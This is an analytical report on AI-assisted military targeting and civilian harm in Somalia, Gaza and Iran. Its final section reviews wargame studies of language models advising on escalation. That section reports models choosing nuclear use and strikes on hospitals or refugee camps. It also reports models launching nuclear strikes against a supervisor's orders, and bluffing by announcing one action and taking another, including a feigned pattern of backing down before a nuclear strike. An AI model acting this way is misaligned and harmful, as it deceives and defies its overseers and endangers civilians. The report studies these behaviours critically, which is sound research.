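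Under this approach, the officer may see an estimate of four, and a rule may send a higher estimate to a superior, but the software is not allowed to decide whether four is excessive. A cut-off is compatible with the ICRC's position as long as everyone treats it, like Corn, as a limit on who may decide.

In practice, informing a decision is harder to separate from making it. The ICRC warns that one program may combine several analyses that people used to do separately, leaving the user only to approve or reject the result. Woodcock sees the same difficulty in tools that supply information without a recommendation, because choosing which facts to show is already a judgement about what is relevant. Dorsey compares a commander who sees only the plans on the screen to someone looking at the world through a straw.

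The ICRC wants users to have time to think and to be able to understand an AI system's output, challenge it, and check it against another source. It points out that the US Army already recognises "tactical patience", or deliberately slowing down, in its guidance as a way to reduce civilian casualties.

Dorsey adds that commanders who keep following a program's advice may lose the skill to judge without it. Her most concrete evidence is a medical study in which doctors became worse at detecting cancer after working with AI support. That makes a similar effect in a headquarters plausible, although commanders may never learn how many people were in the building, while doctors can often find out whether a patient had cancer.

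### The probability of escalation

A planning tool might put a number on the danger of a wider war as well as on harm to civilians. Some just war theorists apply a separate set of principles, called *jus ad vim*, to limited uses of force such as a single missile strike or a special forces raid. Under one of these principles, a high risk of escalation into open war counts against using force. Estimating that risk seems an ideal task for a program that calculates probabilities.

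Renic (2026), in *AI-optimized violence and the suffocation of moral and political wisdom*, doubts that AI can answer the question well. He first concedes that governments have repeatedly overestimated their chances of victory and underestimated the cost of war. In February 2022, both Russian and Western experts widely expected Russia to overwhelm Ukraine quickly. Fear, revenge and frustration have also helped start wars. Software could process more information than any human staff and would not feel humiliated by an enemy. Renic also cites Holmes and Wheeler, who suggest that combining AI analysis with human empathy might calm a nuclear crisis.

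Renic first doubts the data. Models inherit the biases of their training material, language models can invent things, and users may find these errors harder to locate than a human adviser's. Better engineering could reduce such problems. His deeper objection is that past conflicts may not be comparable. Success in Ukraine could mean recovering Crimea, recovering the land lost since 2022 or surviving as an independent state, and each has a different probability. Morale, will and luck also affect the outcome, and no database records them properly.

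Escalation adds a further difficulty, because each side reacts to the other in ways that neither fully foresees. Unlike the blast from a bomb, a government's response depends on how people interpret the attack.

Small errors in such a probability could matter a great deal. Suppose a tool estimates that each of 20 limited strikes has a 2 percent chance of starting a wider war. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one strike does so is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33 percent. If the true figure is 4 percent per strike, that chance rises to about 56 percent. A threshold of 5 percent per strike would allow all 20 strikes in either case. Telling 2 percent from 4 percent would require records of many comparable strikes, and Renic argues that few conflicts are comparable enough.

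The reply about unstated numbers also applies here. A minister who orders a limited strike has already assumed that the risk of escalation is low enough. Writing "2 percent" beside the plan would let others criticize that assumption, and the tool would only have to estimate the risk better than the minister does. Renic does not test AI forecasts of escalation against those of officials, and his historical and philosophical evidence cannot show which would be more accurate.

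Renic worries less about whether forecasts are accurate than about how they can make a political question look like a technical one. In 2011, a sophisticated program would surely have predicted, correctly, that NATO would defeat Muammar Gaddafi's forces in Libya. But the prediction would not have prompted anyone to ask what would happen to the country afterwards. An official who wants to act may find a favourable percentage more persuasive than an adviser's doubts.

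Renic also warns of action bias, an irrational preference for doing something over doing nothing. For example, goalkeepers facing a penalty tend to dive even when they would do better to stand still. An interface that keeps presenting ways to strike could encourage the same habit in officials, particularly if it never lists waiting as an option. This risk is plausible, but Renic offers no experiment with military users to demonstrate it.

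Most of his recommendations aim to preserve time for argument. He wants governments to leave slack in the process, even if this makes it less efficient, so that people can respond to events the software did not predict. He also wants them to test decision-support systems to find the points at which officials are no longer able or inclined to overrule them.

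## Has AI-assisted targeting reduced civilian harm?

Supporters expect AI targeting tools to spare civilians by detecting people whom analysts would have missed, while critics expect them to lead to more strikes and therefore more deaths. Both effects could occur in the same war, and only evidence from real campaigns can show which is larger. The public evidence comes mainly from US strikes in Somalia, Israel's war in Gaza and the US war with Iran.

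### Somalia from December 2017

According to Manson, the US military introduced Project Maven in December 2017 at Baledogle, a Somali air base that housed American special forces. Maven was then a set of computer-vision models that picked out objects such as vehicles in drone video. Palantir joined the project after Google left in 2018.

Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, a joint investigation by Airwars and The Intercept, looked at what happened to civilians before and after that date. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) relays the main counts, from which the deaths per strike follow:

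| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the rise in deaths came with the rise in strikes. The 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians at the earlier average per strike. Of the 54 additional deaths, about 35 correspond to the larger number of strikes and about 19 to the higher average per strike.

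The growth in the number of strikes is much clearer than the rise in the average. A few very bad strikes could account for the higher average, and in samples this small the change from 1 in 7 to just over 1 in 5 could easily be chance. The growth in strikes also fits Maven's stated goals, which include finding more targets and finding them faster.

But US commanders had other reasons to strike more often. In March 2017, the Trump administration declared parts of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Until then, commanders had needed near certainty that the target was present and that the strike would harm no civilians. According to The Nation's *Death From Above*, the new rules let them attack anyone they deemed a member of the insurgent group al-Shabaab, whether or not that person threatened the United States. Their strikes also needed less vetting by other agencies. The administration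 let lower-ranking officers approve strikes, and the military relied more on private contractors.

The timing makes the comparison harder to interpret. The rules were loosened about nine months before Maven arrived, so the "before" period combines some 15 months of strict rules with nine months of loose ones, while the whole "after" period had loose rules. Deaths would probably have risen between the two periods even without Maven. Splitting the first period at March 2017 would help, though it would leave even fewer strikes in each part.

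The Intercept acknowledges that other factors contributed and that isolating AI's role is nearly impossible, because the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used it. It concludes only that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm. That is fair, but the figures are also consistent with Maven having reduced it. For example, the table would look the same if the new rules alone would have led to 100 deaths and Maven held the number to 79.

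The number of deaths is disputed. In February 2020, The Intercept's *New Data Shows the U.S. Military Is Severely Undercounting Civilian Casualties* compared Airwars' estimate of 71 to 139 civilians killed in Somalia since 2007 with the official US count of two, which would leave almost nothing to compare before and after Maven's arrival. Airwars' minimum for just the four years around that arrival is now 104, so the group has either found more deaths since 2020 or changed what it includes.

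Palantir replied to the investigation that Maven's "superior technology" is critical to deterrence and to protecting civilians in war. The reply, as quoted in Bot Mutiny, includes no figures for Somalia, and the article includes no reply from the Pentagon. Manson writes that the early models' accuracy in detecting objects fell below 30 percent in new terrain with uncertain conditions, and sometimes below 10 percent. It is unclear how well they worked in Somalia. They may have done better there because engineers had first trained them on thousands of hours of drone footage from that country.

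### The Barisha strike

Unlike totals, a single strike can show what the software contributed at the moment of decision. In October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of the Islamic State group, near the Syrian village of Barisha. Most American surveillance was focused on the compound. About 300 metres away, two farm workers were driving their friend Barakat home from an olive press.

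Drawing on Manson's book, Shabibi reports that Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and implies that it was the men's vehicle. The ground commander then called in an attack, which killed the two friends, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo. Barakat lost his right arm and part of the use of his left hand. The US military rejected his claim that the attack had harmed civilians. After an investigation by the American broadcaster NPR, the military opened a second review but never released the results.

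On this account, the software correctly detected a vehicle, and the commander decided that it was a threat. A more accurate detector would have led to the same strike, while without a detector the three men might have got home. The same ability could also have protected them, depending on what the staff did with the detection. Lewis and Ilachinski want software to warn crews when a car enters the target area, which also requires noticing a vehicle that people have overlooked.

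### Gaza from October 2023

Israel has used AI on a much larger scale. Its Gospel system recommends buildings and other structures as targets, and its Lavender system rates people. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of Israel's general staff, said in 2023 that an AI-supported targeting unit had produced 100 new targets a day in the 2021 Gaza war. Before that, analysts had sometimes found about 50 in a year.

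Most of what outsiders know about Lavender comes from an April 2024 article by the journalist Yuval Abraham in the Israeli-Palestinian outlet +972 Magazine. Six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers told him that Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for the likelihood of belonging to an armed group. At one stage the system identified 37,000 potential targets, a figure that Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) also notes. One officer said this total rose or fell with the threshold score at which the army began to treat someone as a Hamas operative.

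According to the officers, staff checked a sample of several hundred names about two weeks into the war and found that Lavender had classified 90 percent of them correctly. The army then approved the system for wide use. If the sample was representative, Lavender had wrongly listed about 3,700 of the 37,000 people, although the army did not attack everyone on the list.

The officers also described a program that signalled when a listed man had entered his family home, where the army often bombed him at night. This practice endangered his wife and children even when Lavender had identified him correctly, so more accurate scores would not have protected them.

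The casualty limits come from Abraham's article and from a longer investigation that The New York Times published in December 2024. The newspaper reviewed dozens of military records and interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials. It reported that Israel's military leadership issued the main order at 1 p.m. on 7 October 2023, while the Hamas-led attack on Israel was still under way. The order let mid-ranking officers approve strikes that would previously have needed approval at a more senior level.

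| Source | Situation | Reported limit on civilians at risk |
|---|---|---|
| New York Times | Earlier wars with Hamas | Often none, sometimes 5, rarely 10 or more |
| New York Times | From 7 October 2023 | Up to 20 per strike |
| New York Times | From 8 October 2023 | 500 a day across all strikes, dropped two days later |
| New York Times | From November 2023 | Half the earlier limit for low-ranking militants who posed no imminent threat |
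| +972 Magazine | Junior militants, first weeks of the war | 15 or 20 per strike |
| +972 Magazine | Battalion or brigade commanders | More than 100 on several occasions |

Both investigations report a figure of about 20, which makes it more credible than one set of anonymous sources would. The daily limit of 500 was a cumulative cap, and officials told the Times that they had meant it as a precaution. Michael Schmitt, a scholar of the law of war, warned the newspaper that officers might read it as a quota to fill.

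All these limits applied to rough estimates. The Times reported that officers often relied on a simple statistical model, based mainly on mobile-phone use across a whole neighbourhood. Abraham's sources said that if half the residents of an area had left, the program would count a house that normally held 10 people as holding five. If the family had stayed and taken in five relatives, the house would hold 15 people, but officers would see an estimate of five, and the strike would be allowed even under a limit of 10.

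The Israeli military denied the main claims about Lavender. It said that it did not use an AI system to identify militants or predict who might be one, and described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence sources. It said its analysts had to examine every target independently, weigh the expected harm case by case and refuse any strike that would cause excessive harm. It also denied having a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes. A program that combines records and produces a score could fit both the officers' description and the military's, so the denial leaves much of the dispute open. The military acknowledged to the Times that it had changed its rules of engagement after 7 October, but maintained that its forces still obeyed the law in an unprecedented conflict.

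In April 2025, the Times reported that Israeli intelligence had used AI-assisted analysis of phone calls to find Ibrahim Biari, a Hamas commander, in October 2023. The AI apparently worked well, but the strike that killed Biari also killed more than 125 civilians, by Airwars' count. Locating him more precisely did little to protect the people around him, because commanders were willing to accept so many deaths.

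In August 2025, +972, Local Call and the Guardian reported on a classified Israeli database. In May 2025, the database listed about 8,900 named fighters as dead or probably dead, and Gaza's health ministry had counted about 53,000 deaths. By those figures, named fighters made up about 17 percent of the dead. The Israeli military said the published figures were incorrect. The percentage would also be too low if many dead fighters were missing from the database. It covers all attacks, with or without AI, so it is a reason to doubt that AI made the campaign as a whole precise, but it does not show how many people would have died without Lavender or the Gospel.

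### Iran from 28 February 2026

In the Iran campaign, unlike in Gaza, officials openly credited AI with a large role. The Arms Control Association reports that senior US officials said they had relied on the Maven Smart System to identify top-priority targets and help choose the weapons. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 13,000 in the weeks that Stanley described to Congress. Airwars found that the first days of bombing covered far more sites than any other recent US or Israeli campaign.

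One of those first-day targets was the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. The missiles struck at about 10:45 a.m., during lessons. A fact-finding mission that reports to the UN Human Rights Council counted 157 dead, including 123 children, according to *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026). Fifteen of the dead were six years old. Earlier reports gave higher totals. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported at least 175 in March, and Iranian state media gave 182.

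#### How a school stayed on a target list

The school building had once belonged to the naval base next to it. An Amnesty International analysis of satellite images, cited in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026), found that a wall separating the two appeared between 2013 and 2016. An image from 2018 shows painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. The school had its own website and appeared on Google Maps, but US databases still listed the compound as an Iranian Revolutionary Guard facility.

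*Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026) summarises Bloomberg reporting that at least one American analyst recorded changes at the site as early as 2019. The analyst's remarks went into a system that wasn't linked to the main targeting database, so the people who planned the strike never saw them.

US procedure is supposed to catch such errors. When target data from the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) are old, officers should check them against newer images or data from the agency that handles satellite imagery, as The New York Times (2026) reported in March. Iran's navy had not been a priority for the DIA, which helps explain why nobody had updated the file. When Bloomberg asked about the flaws in the DIA's databases, a spokesperson did not address them and instead described its analysts' work in general terms as thorough,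 according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*.

Accounts of the final days differ on whether the software warned staff about old intelligence. Officials told Bloomberg that some users had expected Maven to flag old records or contradictions in the intelligence, though it was unclear why they believed it would. Maven processed the site with other candidates and recommended it for the first day. But according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, and that staff ignored them for "expediency".

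The two accounts imply different remedies. If users wrongly trusted Maven to find contradictions, they needed better training or a tool that could do it. If they saw warnings and proceeded anyway, they needed more time, or a rule that removed the target until someone had checked it. Both accounts could be true if the warnings appeared in a different program or at an earlier stage of the work.

#### Official findings and replies

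The US military's first internal inquiry found by early March that US forces were probably responsible for the school strike in Iran, according to Stewart and Ali (2026), in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*. On 19 May, Admiral Cooper acknowledged that the inquiry had linked the strike to an American missile. But as of mid-July, military leaders had still not ordered the intelligence review that normally follows such an error, according to CNN's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026).

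By September, officials were telling Bloomberg that the full report had been nearly complete for months. The main failures they described were bad intelligence, outdated satellite images and too much reliance on Maven. They added that the pace of the opening assault had left less time for confirmation. No member of the military's civilian-harm teams, which had lost most of their staff, reviewed the site before launch.

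In the same month, the UN mission reported reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. It judged that US forces did not do everything feasible to verify the target, and that their failure "went beyond mere negligence" because they knew of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian building. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) had already argued in March that using outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions. Both judgements apply whether or not software was involved, because the duty to verify falls on people.

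The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility. President Trump first blamed Iran and later said that nobody would ever be able to say what had happened. A senior official told Bloomberg that the United States does not target civilians. The Pentagon declined to comment on the UN report. In October, Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) reported that the Pentagon would hold back its own findings until after the November midterm elections. No published version had surfaced by early December.

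Palantir told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in the intelligence, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. After the strike, however, it added features that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work said the features had already caught some anomalies. If so, software could prevent a repeat of Minab, though one anonymous remark does not establish how many errors the features catch or miss.

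### Four causes of civilian deaths

The public debate about Minab began with whether AI had mistaken a school for a base. In March, the sources behind Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* said that it had not. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) calls that question too narrow, since AI systems can also amplify existing failures. These positions are compatible, because people may have made the original error and software may have sped up the strike so much that no one could correct it in time.

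It helps to ask whether the result would have been different if only the data, only the thresholds, only the pace or only the software had changed.

The best-supported cause of the Minab strike is incorrect data, without which nobody would have had a reason to attack the school. Such errors can happen without AI. In 1999, NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. George Tenet, then CIA director, told Congress that planners had wrongly located their intended target and that US databases had not recorded the embassy's move.

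A lower casualty limit would probably not have saved the pupils in Minab, because staff who believed the building was military had no reason to count children inside it. The limit mattered far more in Gaza, where it determined which strikes mid-ranking officers could approve, regardless of which software proposed the target.

Another threshold, a maximum age for records, could have mattered in Minab. A rule like the US method's 90-day guideline for imagery, coded as a hard limit, would have blocked any target that had not been checked recently. The warnings that CNN's sources described allowed users to proceed.

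A slower opening assault would have given staff more time to verify old files, but they might still have missed the error. The listing had been wrong for about a decade, and careful officers who trusted the database could have repeated the mistake. Software was also only one reason for the fast pace. Bloomberg's sources said the Trump administration had demanded an overwhelming first blow, and Maven made that demand easier to meet by cutting target-list work from hours to minutes.

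The software's contribution to the harm is the hardest to judge. There is no public sign that a model misread an image in Minab, but Maven may have contributed by recommending the site, speeding up the work and giving some users the impression that it had checked the files. Lavender's reported 10 percent error rate is a more direct software failure, if the officers' account is right. In Barisha, the software appears to have been accurate.

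These causes also multiply one another. In a hypothetical campaign, 1 percent of target files wrongly list a civilian building as military, and a manual check catches 80 percent of those errors. Out of 1,000 targets, 10 are wrong and 2 get through. If haste means the check catches only 40 percent, 6 get through. If software then helps staff prepare 3,000 targets with the same hasty check, 18 get through. Mistaken attacks have risen ninefold, even though the software has not misidentified anything and the share of wrong files is still 1 percent.

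### The comparison that nobody can make

To measure the software's effect, researchers would first have to decide whether to study how AI changes the safety of a given strike or how it changes a campaign's total civilian harm, including deaths in strikes that would not have happened without it. Palantir's claim about precision is mostly about individual strikes, while the criticism based on Somalia is mostly about the total. In the invented campaign, a tool could make no individual strike more dangerous and still greatly increase the total harm to civilians.

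An armed force could answer the first question with an experiment. Two groups of trained staff would receive the same target files, casualty limit and amount of time, but only one group would have the software. The organisers would know the truth about each site and include a few schools that the files listed as barracks. They could then count how many of these schools each group approved as targets and how many civilians each group failed to find. A second round with less time would show whether the software still helped under pressure.

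Answering the second question requires records from real operations. Maven's gradual introduction would have been the best opportunity to do this. Researchers could have compared the change in civilian harm at headquarters that received Maven early with the change over the same months at those that received it later, as long as both worked under similar rules. In Somalia, the rules changed during the period being compared. By 2026, Maven was available to every US combatant command, so few headquarters remain without it for comparison.

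Researchers also need enough strikes to detect a change in civilian harm. Suppose 20 percent of strikes harm civilians and software reduces this to 15 percent. By the usual statistical standards, researchers would need about 900 strikes with the software and 900 without it to have a good chance of detecting the difference. Airwars' Somalia data covered 217 strikes across both periods. The Iran campaign had many times the number of strikes needed, but researchers could make the comparison only if the Pentagon gave them access to its records and enough of the strikes had been planned without Maven.

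Researchers would need records showing, for each strike, which AI tools contributed, the casualty limit in force, the age of the intelligence, the time spent on checks, and both the expected and the actual casualties. They would also need the proposals that officers rejected, because casualty reports don't include strikes that a commander decided against because of a tool's output. Neither the United States nor Israel publishes such records, and some may not exist.

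On the night of 2 February 2024, US forces attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. One strike hit a parked car in Iraq and killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. That month, Schuyler Moore, the chief technology officer of US Central Command, told Bloomberg that machine-learning algorithms had helped identify the targets. The military later accepted that it had killed one civilian in the attacks, and sent al-Rawi's family a letter of condolence.

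When Airwars and The Independent asked about the case in 2026, a military spokesperson first said there was no indication that AI had played any part in the targeting, then said the command had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was among those Moore had described. Airwars has reviewed hundreds of the military's civilian-harm assessments, and none examined the technology used to select the target. Even with a perfect count of the dead, researchers therefore couldn't tell which strikes had used AI.

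Keeping such a record should not be difficult. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which supplies much of the imagery analysis behind US targeting, already attaches a standard notice to AI-generated intelligence products. Strike files and casualty assessments could carry the same notice.

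## Do language models recommend escalation?

Researchers have little direct evidence of whether a language model's advice would widen a war, so they simulate crises and record what models choose. The results depend heavily on the set-up. In one 2026 experiment, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 chose nuclear use in fewer than 2 percent of its answers about escalation, but in another it recommended a nuclear launch in every English-language run.

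### The first simulations

Much of this research builds on an experiment by Rivera and colleagues (2024). *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) reuses the experiment's design and describes it in detail. One language model plays eight countries, each with its own history and goals, in a crisis lasting 14 simulated days. Each day, the model reads a description of the world from each country's point of view and picks that country's actions from a list of 27, ranging from peace talks to nuclear attack. A language model then describes the consequences.

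Rivera and colleagues scored each action for severity, from −2 for de-escalation, such as opening peace talks, to 60 for a nuclear attack. Both the scores and the list of actions are judgements, like the weights and menus in planning software. On this scale, thirty peace initiatives cancel out one nuclear attack. A model that would have consulted an ally first can do so only if someone has listed that option. The score measures only the severity of the actions a model chose, not the probability that a war would widen, which Renic doubts anyone can estimate well.

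The five models were OpenAI's GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4-Base, Anthropic's Claude 2.0 and Meta's Llama 2 Chat. Each simulation began with an invasion, a cyberattack or no crisis, and Rivera and colleagues ran each one ten times. All five models escalated at first, and none de-escalated over the course of a simulation. However, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) point out in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that peaceful actions were more common than escalation. Violent and nuclear choices were rare, though most of the models made some. GPT-4-Base escalated most. It was the only model whose developers had not trained it with human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and developers adjust the model towards the answers the raters prefer.

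Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared models with national security experts in a US-China crisis scenario that had no nuclear options. Most later studies lack such a human comparison. Later summaries differ on how strong the result was. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, writes that the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, while Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, write only that they can be. Both note that the models' answers changed with how the scenario was set up.

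All of these models were superseded long ago. According to Fujimoto and Benz, Xu and colleagues found similar behaviour in 2025 in 12 newer models, including OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini, which reason at length before answering. In some simulations, models launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders, and better reasoning did not prevent this. These newer models were also out of date by late 2026.

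### Payne's nuclear crises

Payne, of King's College London, had GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play games as the leaders of two invented nuclear powers that loosely resemble the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played once against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, both sides assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's move, announced an intention and chose an action. The action could differ from the announcement, so the models could bluff.

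The models chose from 30 options adapted from Kahn's ladder, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. They saw only verbal descriptions, but Payne had assigned each option a number. Nuclear signalling, such as an alert, begins at 125, and the use of tactical nuclear weapons begins at 450. A threat of strategic nuclear strikes is 850, and strategic nuclear war is 1,000. The table gives the share of games in which each model reached these levels.

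| Model | 450 or higher | 850 or higher | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

To imitate the confusion of a real crisis, the program occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more severe one. This is how GPT-5.2 reached 1,000, all-out war, in two games. It had chosen a final nuclear warning in one and an expanded nuclear campaign in the other. Gemini deliberately chose all-out war once, by the fourth turn.

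At least one side reached 450, the ladder's threshold for tactical nuclear use, in 95 percent of the games. Payne concludes that the nuclear taboo, the norm against any use of nuclear weapons, did little to restrain the models. But the 95 percent figure may overstate how often they used nuclear weapons, because the ladder ranks a threat of strategic attack above the actual use of tactical weapons. A model that made the threat without using any nuclear weapon would still count as crossing the tactical threshold. Claude justified one such threat as "staying below actual nuclear use".

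The numbers also affected who won. On each turn, the side whose action had the higher number gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a lead of five points ended the game. A side that conceded while its opponent held firm therefore lost territory. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. Payne calls this "somewhat alarming" and suggests it may be a product of training. The scoring seems a simpler explanation for at least part of it, since a country gained nothing under these rules by ending the crisis peacefully.

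The rules can't fully explain the results, because GPT-5.2 often showed restraint under them. In games without a deadline, it lost to both rivals every time, and its escalation typically peaked at 175. When it played against itself, neither side went beyond nuclear signalling in 40 turns. In games with a deadline, its typical peak rose to 900 and it won six out of eight. In one of these games, it spent 18 turns building a reputation for backing down, then on the next turn ordered multiple nuclear strikes, which it described as "strictly limited" to military targets.

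Payne suspects that training with human feedback made GPT-5.2 reluctant to escalate and that the prospect of certain defeat overcame this reluctance. But the deadlines came with particular stories, such as a regime fighting for survival, so Payne cannot fully separate the effects of the two. Payne also acknowledges that 21 games are too few for statistical confidence in every finding.

The opponent de-escalated after only 25 percent of 268 nuclear-level actions, so the threats usually failed. This is relevant to a staff that receives a plan built on a nuclear threat, although the opponents in these games were also models, and people might respond differently.

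### The same question, five times

Jensen and colleagues used far more trials and a much simpler task. Some work for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and the others for the software supplier Scale AI. Two specialists in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. The researchers turned the 151 scenarios into 9,514 prompts by changing which country the model was advising and adding sentences about the stakes. Eight models answered each prompt five times, giving about 380,000 responses. The models were GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Meta's Llama 4 and four Chinese models.

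In the escalation scenarios, a model could choose no escalation, a threat of conventional force, the use of conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear use. The share of answers that chose either nuclear option ranged from 8 percent for Baidu's ERNIE to 23 percent for GLM, another Chinese model. Almost all of these were threats. Every model chose nuclear use in less than 2 percent of its answers, and Claude never chose it. Gemini was the most likely to choose no escalation, at 58 percent, and also the most likely to choose nuclear use, at 1.9 percent, a combination that an average score would hide.

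Perhaps the most useful finding for a headquarters is that the models often changed their answers when a prompt was repeated. All five answers agreed on only 43 percent of the escalation prompts. On 24 percent, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. The Chinese model DeepSeek did this on 42 percent. One officer might be advised to make a nuclear threat, while a colleague who asked the same question a minute later might not.

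The nuclear share also varied with the country the models advised. Averaged across the models, it was 31 percent for North Korea, 20 percent for Pakistan and 10 percent for the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this bias, because states have different nuclear doctrines. Pakistan, for example, threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack. Elbaum and Panter summarise an earlier test of seven models, in which the most aggressive answers came when models played the United States or Britain. That test covered foreign policy more broadly and used older models, so both findings may be right.

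Adding sentences to the prompts had smaller effects. In one version, the researchers added that the state's survival was in danger and that a strategic nuclear strike was a possible response. This raised the nuclear share by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek and by about 4 points each for GPT-5.2 and GLM. The other five models showed no significant change.

Jensen and colleagues also checked whether their list of options had forced models into answers they would not otherwise have given. They reran a sample of prompts with "None of the above" as an extra option, and models chose it in 12 of 64 escalation answers. Across all topics, most of the alternatives that models proposed combined the listed options or added conditions to them. The list had therefore left out some answers, but probably not enough to explain the main results.

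### Strikes on civilian targets

A nation can score low for escalation and still attack civilian sites such as hospitals. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) adapted Rivera and colleagues' design to measure breaches of the law of war. Six invented countries, all played by the same model, fought an air war over 14 turns. On each turn, a country could take three actions from a list of 30. Five of these actions were strikes on civilian sites, such as a hospital or a refugee camp. Another five were strikes on sites with both military and civilian uses, such as a bridge or a power plant. The legality of this second group of strikes depends on the circumstances.

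GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 each played 30 simulations. Llama attacked at least one civilian site in about two-thirds of its simulations, GPT-4o in about a third and Gemini in about a sixth. Llama averaged 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation, or about 1.4 percent of the 252 actions available if every country used all of its actions. An adviser that suggests an illegal attack about once in 70 recommendations would still be dangerous in a long campaign.

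Drinkall also assigned each civilian or dual-use target a "simulated" casualty value, a measure inspired by the US casualty cut-off value. Each value is the average number of casualties in three real attacks from an Uppsala University conflict database. A bridge counts as 5 casualties, a railway station as 30 and a hospital as 210. The average value of the strikes that models chose rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five.

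This resembles the upward drift in accepted harm that Dorsey fears, but it is limited evidence of it. The casualty values never changed during a simulation, so the increase means that models moved on to different kinds of target, not that they accepted more deaths for the same military gain. Strikes on military targets had no casualty value, so an attack on an airbase beside a village added nothing to the measure, however many villagers it would have killed. Drinkall describes the values as rough approximations for comparing models, and concedes that the action list may have encouraged aggression because half of the options involved force.

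### One escalation in more than 700 decisions

Six months before publishing the nuclear games, Payne had reported a much calmer result. Payne (2025), in *An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk*, gave models one decision at a time, with no opponent to react. GPT-4o, o3, Gemini 1.5 Pro and two versions of Claude Sonnet 4 advised on a maritime crisis, a border dispute and a threatened trade route. In each case they could:

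- negotiate, for a certain gain of 0.5 points;
- match the other side, for a 50 percent chance of 1 point;
- escalate, for a 25 percent chance of 2 points.

All three have the same expected value of 0.5, so expected points give no reason to prefer any of them. Payne tested whether models take more risks when the text describes a loss than when it describes a gain, as people often do. In the maritime and border scenarios, they generally did, but they chose to escalate only once in more than 700 decisions. In a sports scenario with the same odds, they took the riskiest option 86 percent of the time when their team was behind. Payne concluded that the language of diplomacy makes models cautious and called the earlier warnings about escalation "overly simplistic".

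The number of escalations counted depends on which option is labeled "escalate". When the maritime crisis was presented as a loss, models chose to match the other side in 75 percent of their decisions. Matching seems to have included sending forces into the disputed waters, which many officers would regard as escalation. Language also made a difference, and in a French version of the border dispute, the same models chose to escalate in 12 of 245 decisions.

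In Payne's two experiments, Claude Sonnet 4 escalated at most once in the English scenarios but reached the tactical level or higher 86 percent of the time in the nuclear games.

### Why the results conflict

Three of the 2026 experiments tested GPT-5.2, which allows a similar comparison. The third is from Touchent (2026), *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*. A model advises a nuclear-armed state in the last round of a board game against an opponent that has no nuclear weapons. Touchent told the model that the state's leaders expect it to win and did not mention civilians in the instructions. A launch wins the game immediately, and the opponent cannot retaliate. Touchent tested nine models in four languages, with 30 runs for each combination of model, language and state of play.

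| GPT-5.2's task | Result |
|---|---|
| Recommend one of five options to a real state | Nuclear use in under 2% of answers |
| Lead an invented nuclear power, no deadline | 450 or higher in 17% of games |
| Lead an invented nuclear power, with a deadline | 450 or higher in every game |
| Advise in the last round of a game that a launch would win | Launch in 100% of English runs |

Part of the gap comes from how the results were counted. Jensen and colleagues counted answers, whereas Payne counted games with at least one such choice. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average. If a model had an independent 2 percent chance of choosing nuclear use on each turn, it would have about a 28 percent chance of choosing it at least once in a game of that length.

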